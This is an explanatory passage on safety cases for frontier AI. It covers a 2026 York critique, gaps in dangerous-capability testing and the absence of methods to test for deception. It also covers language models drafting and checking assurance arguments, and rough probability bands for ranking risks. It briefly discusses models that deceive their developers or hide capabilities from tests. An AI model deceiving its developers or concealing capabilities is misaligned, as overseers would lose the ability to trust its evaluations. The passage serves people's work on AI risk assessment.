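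Several AI companies and research groups have proposed safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Researchers at the University of York argued in 2026 that this work has significant limitations, even where it borrows explicitly from established safety engineering. They reworked an example about models that deceive their developers or could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, to show how methods from other industries could improve such safety cases.

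Their criticism is fair to the extent that a safety case depends on the hazard analysis behind it. If developers argue that a model is safe because it failed dangerous-capability tests, they need evidence that the tests would have revealed the capability and that nobody will later give the model better tools. Developers can reply that the early examples were sketches of what an argument might look like. Established methods also don't include a way to test for deception, so better structure would make that gap easier to see but wouldn't fill it.

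Language models could also help to write the cases. Adelard cites a NASA review of at least 42 works that proposed using them to produce or assess assurance arguments, including to find possible objections. This could be useful, but if a developer used copies of one model to write an argument and to look for flaws in it, the copies would share many of the same blind spots.

### The case for rough numbers

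Wisakanto and colleagues argue that many current assessments already depend on unwritten assumptions, and that estimating a band forces people to state them. Two assessors who both call a risk "low" may appear to agree until one writes 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. They can then find out which step they disagree about. Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that these estimates have the precision of a measured failure rate.

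Rough numbers can also be enough to rank risks. Suppose risk A has a yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and would harm 1,000 people, while risk B has a yearly probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 and would harm two people. The expected harm is 1 to 10 people a year for A and 0.02 to 0.2 for B. A company should deal with A first even if the estimate for A is four times too high. Nuclear analysts had some success with this use of PRA in the Reactor Safety Study.

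If risk B would harm 200 people, its range is 2 to 20, which overlaps with A's, so the bands no longer show which risk is larger. The company could still use the pathways to look for a safeguard that would reduce both risks, or for the measurement that would narrow the bands most. But it could not justify reporting that either risk was below a limit of, say, five people a year.
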